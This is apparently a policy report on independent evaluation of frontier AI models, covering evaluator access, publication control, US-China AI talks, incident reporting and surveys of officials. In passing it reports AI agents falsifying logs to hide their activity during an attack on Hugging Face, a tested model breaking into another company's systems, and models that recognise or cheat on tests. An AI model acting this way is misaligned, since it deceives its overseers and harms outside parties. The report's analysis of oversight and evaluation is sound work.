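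According to thezvi, OpenAI's ostensible reason for dismissing the three employees was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, they could make the remaining staff more cautious about what they tell evaluators, even approved ones.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Anthropic's comparison with banking partly supports this gradual approach, because the resident examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks work under rules that took a long time to develop.

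Fear of leaks alone cannot explain the difference between the companies, because both have valuable secrets. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, but OpenAI had also worked with METR and Apollo before. OpenAI was probably under more legal pressure, since California's lawsuit came in the same week as its announcement. Neither company has explained why its terms differ from the other's, so the reason remains uncertain.

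### Who decides what evaluators publish

Evaluators' access is less useful to the public if the developer controls their report. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, published in October 2026, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Amodei had said a month earlier that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their "editorial independence".

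Two people familiar with the talks, cited in the report, said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October because they feared evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. The parties had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator from working inside two developers at once. Anthropic's position appeared to have softened by 8 October, and a week later the company announced that it could not veto METR's reports.

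Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

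These replies do not rule out the account. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some reports, and its published terms include them. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the company's chemical and biological weapons assessment on those terms. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. Those in the top tier, which only METR has reached, also get employee-like access.

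Anthropic has a reasonable case for starting new evaluators in the lowest tier. Outsiders who don't know how a company's systems work may misread them, and publishing the wrong paragraph of a report on how to defeat biological safeguards can do real damage. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) says that the company gave both misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons for keeping some safety information private. Outsiders can't easily separate these two reasons.

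A right to criticise redactions helps with this problem. If METR says that Anthropic removed a passage without good reason, readers learn of the dispute but still cannot judge who is right. OpenAI's terms give Apollo a similar right. They also let OpenAI ask to delay publication, a provision that does not appear in accounts of METR's terms at Anthropic. A delay can give a developer time to fix a vulnerability, but it can also hold a report until after the model release it might have affected.

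Evaluators with formal rights still depend on the company. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their report, and the two groups changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They stood by their findings and said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their decisions about drafting and redaction.

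That unusually candid admission describes an influence that would not appear in any contract. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, described the same pressure to Axios, saying that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". The White House accord of September 2026 did little to change this because it did not specify how evaluators should work or what they could publish.

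### Time, queries and money

Many limits on testing have little to do with secrecy. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), some testers said they now had days with a new model instead of weeks. They often shared one connection to the model with other testers, and it accepted only a limited number of queries.

Such a cap can sharply reduce what a test can find. Suppose four testers have five days and share a connection that accepts 60 queries a minute. Together they can make 432,000 queries, or 108,000 each. If a hacking task takes a model about 500 queries, and each task must be repeated ten times to get a reliable result, each tester can cover only 21 tasks. In three weeks, each could cover about 90. Both figures assume that the software works from the first minute.

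Outside evaluators' access to models before release varied by developer, according to a 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers on safety. The longest continuous access an evaluator had was two to three weeks for OpenAI's GPT-5, three to five weeks for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more than five weeks for xAI's Grok 4. Google and xAI capped the number of queries, though at higher levels than for customers. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported no cap and said that evaluators could publish without its approval once the model was out.

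These figures come largely from the companies' own survey answers, and more time does not necessarily mean a better test. Google and xAI did not name their evaluators, so outsiders cannot ask those evaluators whether they had adequate access. OpenAI gave evaluators less time but named nine outside testers, including CAISI and UK AISI, and let METR publish a full report.

Testing has also become more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder hacking test based on serious software flaws that were not yet public. Each flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000 on the market, where the Russian and North Korean governments are among the bidders. Buying 20 for a test would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model. Models that recognise tests or cheat on them add to the cost because researchers have to check the results more carefully.

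Governments are also short of staff. CAISI has fewer than 200 people to examine models from companies that employ thousands of researchers, and only staff with security clearance can work on its classified tests. Even if a developer offered unlimited access, there might be nobody available to use it. The investigation at OpenAI had this problem on a small scale. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

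Outside testers can also cause accidents. In the summer of 2026, Irregular, a company testing Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, mistakenly gave the model internet access, and the model broke into another company's systems. After that, a developer might reasonably want to supervise outside tests, especially of models without safeguards. But developers' own tests have failed in similar ways, so such accidents are more a reason to improve containment than to keep outsiders away.

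### When a short test amounts to a refusal

A developer that limits outside testing to five days may be making an honest compromise, or it may want to claim outside scrutiny without risking a bad result. Its other choices sometimes show which is true, but the length of the test alone cannot.

The most useful evidence is probably how a developer responds when an evaluator asks for more. OpenAI first offered METR and Redwood two days on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack. After the researchers pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI extended the visit to six days over three trips and gave them a more complete set of transcripts on the last trip. This response suggests that the company had underestimated the work, or at least that it would give way under pressure, even though its original offer looked close to a refusal.

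It also matters whether the developer was really short of time. OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5 finished only after its own staff were using the model widely. A developer in that position could have let evaluators start earlier, though this would have taken staff time and the model would have been less finished. A company that plans to release a model within days of finishing its training has less time to offer, although it also chose the release date.

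A launch deadline cannot explain limits that continue after release. Once the model is on sale, a leak about the launch no longer matters, and a developer that was only short of time can let evaluators continue testing. If it still refuses access to a version without safeguards, it is more likely to be protecting secrets or avoiding bad news. METR's wider access to GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a developer can provide such a version without sharing its weights.

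A developer acting in good faith should also have little objection to evaluators saying that they had too little time. Apollo regards its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI as essential to the pilot. Such terms let evaluators warn the public when a test was weak. Otherwise, the developer can advertise that an outside organisation examined the model, and readers have no way to know how little that organisation saw.

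By these standards, Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 was a refusal of pre-release access, whoever asked for it, because UK AISI did not get even a short test. OpenAI's embedded assessments are an example of narrowing, and it is too early to say whether they will remain narrow. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls its six weeks on site an initial exercise. The two organisations say they intend to follow it with about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models and information on how test results affect release decisions. If the second assessment does not happen, or OpenAI keeps it to the terms of the first, OpenAI's critics will have a much stronger case.

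## Why do governments share so little with each other?

Much of what governments know about frontier models comes from developers, and allies hold back partly because sharing it usually means disclosing those developers' secrets. Rivals also worry that anything they share will help the other side build stronger models. Even allies can be refused access to models. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked that new American models be kept from UK AISI.

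### What allied institutes gain and lose

The main forum for allies is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in 2024 under American leadership. Members committed to sharing research, results from their own evaluations, ways of interpreting tests, and technical tools, but only "as appropriate". In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) tries to work out what that should mean for the British and American institutes, which have the most to share because their countries host frontier developers.

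Both institutes could gain a good deal from sharing more. If the network's members agree on test methods, developers face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. Openness could also make other governments more willing to cooperate later. Both institutes have limited capacity, so they also benefit when partners build on their research instead of repeating it.

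The most immediate risk is that developers will stop cooperating and tell an institute less if it passes on their secrets too freely. An institute without legal powers can do little about that, and it may not even know what to ask for.

Every additional recipient also makes a leak more likely. For illustration, if each institute had a 2% chance of leaking a given document, independently of the others, sharing it with ten institutes would carry about an 18% risk of a leak. A leaked evaluation can do harm even if it contains no code or weights. Thurnherr notes that results can point a competitor or a malicious group towards research it would not otherwise have thought promising.

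Thurnherr suggests that the institutes sort information by whether it includes a developer's secrets and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security. If neither is true, they should share the information by default. If either is clearly true, they should keep it from the network, though they might still share it with one trusted ally. They should decide uncertain cases one by one.

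| Share by default | Decide case by case | Keep from the network for now |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons about running an institute | Early research on safety and evaluations | Test results before a model's release |
| Standards for evaluations and for managing risk | Forecasts of risks and capabilities | Access to unreleased models |
| Test software | Detailed test methods | Detailed reports of cyberattacks on developers |
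| Definitions of an AI incident | Test results after a model's release | Weights and other trade secrets |

Under this scheme, the network's members would not get the information that could best help them prevent a dangerous release. They might see an institute's test results once customers had the model, but not while the developer could still hold it back. Withholding reports of cyberattacks could likewise leave other institutes less time to prepare for the misuse of a stolen model, but sharing a detailed report might help thieves steal the next one.

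The scheme is a proposal, and Thurnherr expects it to need frequent revision. Still, it fits the little public information about joint tests by allies. Bucknall and colleagues mention a pilot exercise in which the network used two members' test software, Inspect from Britain and Moonshot from Singapore. Thurnherr would share such software by default. Only the American and British institutes ran the joint test of OpenAI's o1, which was unreleased at the time. It is harder to establish what the network's members withheld from each other, since institutes have little reason to publish this.

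### Classified tests and small institutes

Because American testing is voluntary, CAISI depends on developers' goodwill. Thurnherr expects this dependence to weaken if the institutes gain the power to demand information.

Classification can block an exchange even if the developer agrees. CAISI's scientists could not share classified results with a foreign institute on their own authority, and many institutes in a broad network would probably have no staff cleared to read them. If more American testing becomes classified, CAISI will probably be able to share less with allies.

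Exchange is lopsided because institutes have unequal capacity. An institute in a country without a frontier developer has less direct access to information about new models, so it would mostly receive results from the British and American institutes. Preparing material for partners also takes staff time, which CAISI is short of. Thurnherr still thinks the larger institutes should help the others improve, partly because several institutes ought to check important results, and nobody is well placed to notice mistakes if most members can only read the findings of two institutes.

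None of these obstacles explains the White House's reported request very well. UK AISI had already tested unreleased models from both developers. The official who defended the request did not mention leaks or poor testing, only that the developers were American. That suggests the administration wanted to be first to examine its own country's models, a preference that better security in London would not change. The request was for a delay, so UK AISI could in principle test the models later.

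### Four risks of working with a rival

Despite their countries' rivalry, American and Chinese researchers work together on AI more than those of any other two countries, including on AI safety, according to Bucknall and colleagues. The two governments have done much less, and the paper describes four risks that could make them hesitate.

- **Advancing dangerous capabilities everywhere.** Some safety techniques also make models more capable. Developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to behave better, for example, but the same training makes the model more useful.
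- **Helping a rival catch up.** The country that is ahead may fear that its partner will learn more from the joint work than it does.
- **Exposing sensitive information.** Joint work may reveal national secrets about technologies other than AI.
- **Creating openings for harm.** A dishonest partner could misuse shared computers or plant a backdoor, which is a hidden way into a system.

They consider these risks in four areas of research and find verification and protocols easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise governments to avoid the latter two.

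| Area | Why cooperation can be fairly safe | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: ways to check claims about AI systems | Much of the work confirms claims without improving a model | Experts may learn about a rival's chips or data centres; a backdoor could let a country fake compliance |
| Protocols: shared standards and good practice | Countries mostly write down what all of them already know | Countries may push standards that favour their own companies |
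| Infrastructure: shared software and computing power | General test software reveals little | A partner could use the computers to build dangerous systems or tamper with shared tools |
| Evaluations: methods for testing models | Tests for bias or false statements reveal few secrets | Some methods improve models; joint tests can give a rival access to the models themselves |

Verification is a relatively good candidate for cooperation because it requires less new information than an evaluation does. An evaluator might try to discover what data a developer used to train a model, whereas a verifier would only need to confirm or refute the developer's claim that it used a particular dataset. And a method for proving how much computing power a training run used would not help anyone build a better model.

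Developing such a method can still be risky. To build checks into chips, engineers may need to know a lot about how the other country's chips work. A country might also help design a verification system in order to weaken it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these systems in public and paying outsiders to find flaws, so that a backdoor would be harder to hide.

Protocols need even less access, because officials can write a standard without using anyone's model. They might agree on what counts as an AI incident, how to set a threshold for unacceptable risk, or how a developer should protect its weights. The danger is mostly political, since governments and companies have used standards bodies to advance their own interests. Bucknall and colleagues cite China as an example but consider such misuse the exception.

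Bucknall and colleagues judge only the risks of cooperation and leave its benefits in each area to later research, so the safest areas are not necessarily the most useful. American and Chinese experts could exchange tests for biased answers with little danger, but neither government would learn from them whether the other's models can help someone build a weapon. The good rating for verification also covers only joint research on methods. Using those methods on real data centres and models brings back the trade-off between transparency and security.

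### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese presidents first discussed AI at a summit in 2023, and their officials held a dialogue on it in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The official dialogue then lapsed. When Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they discussed reviving it but made no formal agreement to do so.

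Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, in New York on 20 September. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the United States formally proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent did not explain how it would work.

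Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, and their governments issued nearly identical written statements. These establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", schedule another exchange for November, and record an agreement to set up a channel for incidents. The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains is Trump's preferred name for AI. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the American statement leaves several questions open, including when the channel will start, which incidents would justify using it, and what each side would have to tell the other.

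*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, helps explain why the text is so thin. In it, people involved in the talks on the Chinese side say that time was very short and that the two countries left specific problems for November. The proposed agenda was demanding and included a common scale for grading AI risks, the deadline for reporting an incident, the information each side would share, and what would happen if one failed to report.

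Testing became part of the public agenda on 10 November, when Bessent said in New York that the United States expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Even if that happened in full, it would fall well short of joint testing, because officials could describe how they test for a dangerous capability without giving the other country access to a model.

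Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's dangers and keep it under human control, according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The account does not mention tests or the incident channel.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This went beyond the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons, but VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

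The two countries may have left the exchange on testing to a separate meeting of officials. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that both sides had confirmed the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, but it is unclear whether that meeting took place. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) still described developers' duties before release as the next topic worth discussing. There is therefore no public evidence that the two countries had exchanged test methods by early December, though a quiet exchange between officials might not have left any.

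| Measure | Proposed | Agreed | In writing | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular AI dialogue | Discussed in May 2026 | September 2026 | Both governments' September statements | A first round in September; a second due on 27 November, outcome unknown |
| Incident channel | By the United States in September 2026 | September 2026 | Both statements, without a start date or threshold | No public sign that it is working |
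| Exchange of methods for testing before release | By Bessent on 10 November 2026 | Unclear | No known joint text | No public evidence |
| Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Unclear | November 2026, according to Bessent | No | No public means of checking |

The record looks less bleak when judged by whether the two governments are talking at all. They held at least one official round of talks in 2026, after a gap of more than two years. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

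### How the rivalry enters the talks

On 8 September, less than two weeks before Bessent and He met, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. The agencies, which included the National Security Agency, said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. China called the accusation groundless.

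The accusation matters for joint testing because a tester's queries can look just like a distiller's. If American officials believe that Chinese companies copy models with their government's knowledge, they have reason to distrust a Chinese request for special access, even for a safety test. The objection is weaker against exchanging test methods or incident reports, since neither requires access to a model. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Lim and Kok that the two governments could discuss distillation at later meetings, once they trusted each other more.

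The two governments have also been arguing about chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had forecast that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. China's commerce ministry said the new rules violated understandings between the two presidents and warned of countermeasures.

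The AI talks have not publicly dealt with chips. Neither government's September passage on AI mentions them, though it isn't clear whether officials agreed to leave them out or handled them elsewhere. Keeping the subjects apart may have helped the talks continue. Xi met Trump despite the new rules, and on 24 November China extended its suspension of export curbs on several critical minerals.

The separation is harder to maintain in Chinese arguments about fairness. A week before the Shenzhen meeting, the China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) accused the United States of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting exports of advanced technology to China. Beijing has also objected to safety measures that could stop it from catching up. From this view, an American request for information about Chinese models could look like another way of protecting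 the American lead.

Trump has expressed the opposite suspicion, telling reporters after the September summit that China wanted to stop American progress. Though he had just agreed to the dialogue, he added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He put the lead at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argues that Trump's confidence in the lead also makes it easier for him to approve talks. A belief that the United States is ahead may therefore encourage talks but discourage any exchange that could narrow the gap.

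China seems to resist limits on AI development more than warnings about accidents. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, several Chinese experts rejected American executives' calls for a slowdown but favoured working with the United States on safety, as DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports. One of them, Gong Ke, suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports. The experts were not speaking for the government, but their position suggests that an incident channel would be easier to agree on than joint limits.

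The two governments also disagree about where these talks should take place. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said in September that China was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China may therefore hesitate to let talks between the two countries replace broader ones.

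### What the incident channel still needs

Suppose AI agents from an American company accidentally break into a Chinese hospital's computers. Chinese officials might mistake this for a deliberate attack and have only minutes or hours to decide how to respond. An early call from Washington could prevent retaliation. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that a channel for such calls requires the two countries only to recognise that both are vulnerable, not to trust each other first.

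Washington can't warn Beijing about an incident it hasn't heard about. The AI developer would probably know first, and it might hesitate to tell anyone if it feared being sued or losing customers. That is why Paul Triolo puts domestic reporting rules first. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, likewise thinks private companies are missing from the plan.

California and New York already require some reports, but a national government would need to receive them quickly enough to act. New York's window of about 72 hours may suit a regulator investigating what went wrong, but it is much too long for officials trying to show that an attack still under way is an accident. American and Chinese rules would also have to be roughly comparable. If American developers had to report every escape and Chinese developers only the worst ones, the United States would regularly disclose its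 companies' failures and learn little in return.

The governments then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. Experts interviewed by VOA suggested different thresholds. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Chan expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a hacking accident that shuts down a hospital.

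These thresholds can lead to different decisions. Australia says that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal. If the portal had been Chinese, Triolo's trigger would have required a call to Beijing, but Chan's might not have unless the intrusion had also caused serious damage.

A low threshold for reporting incidents would produce earlier warnings but many more of them. UK AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in one set of hacking tests. If governments had to report every such event to each other, they would repeatedly embarrass their own developers, and the officials receiving the reports might stop paying attention. A high threshold would avoid this but could prevent warnings in the confusing early hours, when they would help most. The governments could use two levels, with routine reports between technical staff and urgent calls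 for serious harm. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks both leaders should quickly be told of an incident affecting the systems that control nuclear weapons.

Someone also has to answer when one government calls another in an emergency. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. Triolo suggests having dedicated technical staff take the calls, perhaps within existing AI safety institutions. They would be better able than diplomats to explain what an AI agent was doing and how to stop it.

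Even a prompt call may not settle whether the incident was an accident, because a government that attacked deliberately could send the same message. The receiving government would want evidence, such as records of what the agents did and the instructions they received. Those records might reveal how the developer's systems work and which defence failed, so Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The records might also be wrong. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

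## How do decision-makers' views differ?

Joint tests and incident channels depend on the consent of fairly few people in companies and governments, and hardly anyone has systematically asked them about it. Nothing published seems to show how many company leaders or senior officials would accept joint testing with a rival, or on what terms. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) identifies only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, a survey of 690 local officials about technologies such as self-driving cars. The closest substitutes are a 2023 survey of specialists, a 2026 survey of people who work in American national security, and many opinion polls.

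### Surveys of specialists, officials and the public

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey sent to 92 specialists about 50 safety measures that leading developers might adopt. Fifty-one replied, including some of the developers' own staff. Almost all respondents wanted outside audits before a powerful model's release, but support for involving competitors was much weaker. Letting researchers from other developers scrutinise a model before release ranked third from last. Telling other developers about a coming release ranked last and was the only proposal without majority support.

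But nobody disagreed that developers should share threat intelligence and news of security incidents with each other. Developers have since acted largely in line with these views, preferring outside evaluators to competitors and sharing reports of attackers more readily than tests of their own models. Their reluctance therefore predates the stock market plans and lawsuits of 2026.

Many of the specialists were unsure about scrutiny by competitors rather than opposed to it. On average, the developers' employees agreed with the 50 proposals more strongly than academics did. The groups did not differ significantly on any single proposal, though a survey this small could easily miss a moderate difference. Participants at a workshop for the same specialists said the obstacles included antitrust law, legal liability and the fear of being the only company to slow down.

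*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) surveyed 111 practitioners, 87% of whom were current or former US government employees. The Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe, supported the work. The practitioners rated testing as the most effective protection against an AI catastrophe and international coordination as the least effective. Yet 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and only 10% were opposed. Some of the others gave conditional support and questioned whether such agreements could be enforced. A fair number of these practitioners seem to want an agreement but doubt that it would work.

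The survey closed just before the attack on Hugging Face, according to its lead author, who is quoted in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026). The practitioners therefore gave their answers before the conditions of late 2026.

Ordinary Americans are more enthusiastic about both testing and treaties. Large majorities supported them in polls by Verasight (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026) and the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (*Common Ground 2026*, 2026). *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) found similar support for monitoring the most capable systems.

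| Who answered, and when | Question or proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 51 specialists, April–May 2023 (Schuett and colleagues) | Developers should commission outside audits before release | 98% agreed |
| The same specialists | Developers should let researchers from other developers scrutinise powerful models before release | 15% disagreed and 18% did not know; average of 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2 |
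| The same specialists | Developers should notify other developers before release | 42% agreed; average of 0.4 |
| 111 US national security practitioners, April–July 2026 (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | How effective is each measure against catastrophic AI risk? | Testing 74% or 79%, as the report gives both figures; international coordination 44% |
| 2,000 US adults, March–April 2025 (Sargent and colleagues) | How important is it to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems? | 78% chose 6 or more out of 10 |
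| 2,509 US adults, February 2026 (Program for Public Consultation) | The US should work with other nations on a treaty to regulate large-scale AI | 77% in favour, including 82% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans |
| 1,690 US adults, July 2026 (Verasight) | Independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment | 89% in favour |

None of the poll questions in the table is about letting a competitor or a foreign government examine an American model, which is what decision-makers tend to resist. Support is also harder to interpret when pollsters mention the risk of falling behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether to slow down if the country might fall behind. In a Quinnipiac University poll from about the same time,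 81% put safety ahead of staying in the lead, while 69% thought it important to keep competing with China, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. People can consistently hold both views, but a politician could quote either figure.

Sargent and colleagues also asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI. The most common answer was "none of the above." Of those who chose one of the options, more than half preferred a multinational or a public-private partnership, even though most respondents wanted the United States to lead in AI. Voters, at least in the United States, may therefore accept more cooperation than governments have pursued.

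### What each party wants first

Lobbying, public statements and official documents are better evidence of the parties' interests than these surveys, but weaker evidence of what people privately believe. A company or government may ask for one thing because it expects to be refused, or because it wants something else.

| Party | What it fears losing | What it asks for first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
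| Leading developers | Time and customers to competitors that escape review | Reviews that also cover those competitors | Reported lobbying; the fear is inferred |
| Trailing developers | Time and staff spent on reviews meant for stronger models | Reviews that concentrate on the leaders | Reported lobbying; the fear is inferred |
| Company leaders | Their position, if they slow down alone | Coordination backed by government | Public statements |
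| Safety staff | The ability to understand and control the models | Openness about training, and the means to slow down | Signed statement and comments |
| Security agencies | Secrecy about methods of attack and defence | Classified tests and early access | Official orders; partly inferred |
| Economic ministries | Growth, investment and exports | Light or voluntary rules | Mostly inferred from their duties |
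| The United States | Its technological lead | Warnings of incidents, without opening up its models | Official proposals and Trump's remarks |
| China | The chance to catch up, and a say in the rules | A part in writing the rules | Official statements and state media |
| Smaller states | Access to models that other countries control | Reliable access and a share of test results | Little direct evidence |

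### Leading and trailing developers

When OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied together in July 2026, they wanted government reviews to cover lagging competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI as well as themselves, according to The Information. Some of those competitors wanted the government to concentrate on OpenAI and Anthropic, because those two companies' models were considered the most capable and therefore potentially the most dangerous.

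Both positions have a respectable safety argument, and both suit the companies that hold them. A 30-day review that applies only to the two leaders gives their competitors time to catch up. If the review covers everyone, companies with weaker models have to spend money and staff time on checks that may find little. Developers can therefore all support testing in principle while lobbying against the version that would burden them most.

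The companies and the government also discussed testing models for hacking and other dangerous capabilities to decide which ones need a longer review. This would be fairer than naming companies, since a trailing developer would face the longer review only once its model became dangerous enough. The parties would still have to agree on the threshold. The administration has not published its framework, so outsiders cannot tell whose preferences the framework reflects.

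OpenAI and Anthropic also warned about Chinese open-source models, whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic publicly called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation but said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, according to Willison (2026). Developers that publish their weights can hardly object to outsiders examining a released model, because anyone can do so without permission. But they cannot recall the copies if a test finds something dangerous, so testing before release matters more for them than for a company that keeps its model on its own servers.

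### Company leaders and their staff

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published "Pacing the Frontier", the statement on competitive pressure that the class action later cited. They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and that progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing that progress, but did not call for a slowdown at that point. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their situation as a classic prisoner's dilemma.

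A first-day copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Almost a quarter withheld their names, some perhaps because they worried about their employers' reaction. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) quotes a rough estimate that the signers made up 10% of Anthropic's workforce, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. Those percentages probably understate support among researchers, because the employee totals came from LinkedIn and would include people in sales and other jobs.

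Company leaders also supported the statement. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language. In public, at least, leaders and safety staff at these companies agree that they may need to slow down together. SpaceXAI was absent, so the agreement does not extend to the whole industry.

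Leaders and staff may still differ over what to do first. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the statement, wanted the company to start by being more open about training, the internal use of models, and safeguards, much of which it could do without waiting for anyone. Supporting an international effort requires little of a company until the effort succeeds. A few months after endorsing the statement, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly still seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish.

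Some safety staff also think testing cannot provide enough reassurance. A Google DeepMind employee who signed as Xerxes wrote that people can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so "when it matters". Someone with this view would welcome joint testing but also want a way to stop development if the tests proved inadequate. A company leader, by contrast, could treat the same tests as a reason to continue.

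### Who in government can agree to a test

A government may be unable to share information because no single office has both the technical knowledge to run a test and the authority to agree to one. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the expertise-authority gap and finds it in both Washington and Beijing.

In Washington, CAISI has the most experience of testing frontier models, but it has no power over their release and is politically weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to stop publishing evaluations for the time being. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office have more influence but mainly handle intelligence and network security. Treasury leads the talks with China but has a small staff and no traditional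 role in AI policy. The Energy Department has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024, but it does not lead the talks.

In China, the Cyberspace Administration controls online content and clears AI services before launch, while other bodies handle industrial policy, economic planning and state security. None of them specialises in judging the risks of frontier models. China's nearest counterpart to CAISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes that does not test models, though some of its members do. The foreign ministry can negotiate on China's behalf but lacks the rank to tell the security services or economic planners what to disclose.

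Security and economic officials also want different things from testing. American security agencies can accept it if they control it, keep the threshold for review classified and see the results first. Officials mainly concerned with growth or competition with China have more reason to worry that a voluntary review will become a licensing requirement. Economic officials in Beijing face resistance even from Chinese companies. The National Data Administration, which sits under the economic planning commission, reportedly met opposition when it tried to inventory corporate data.

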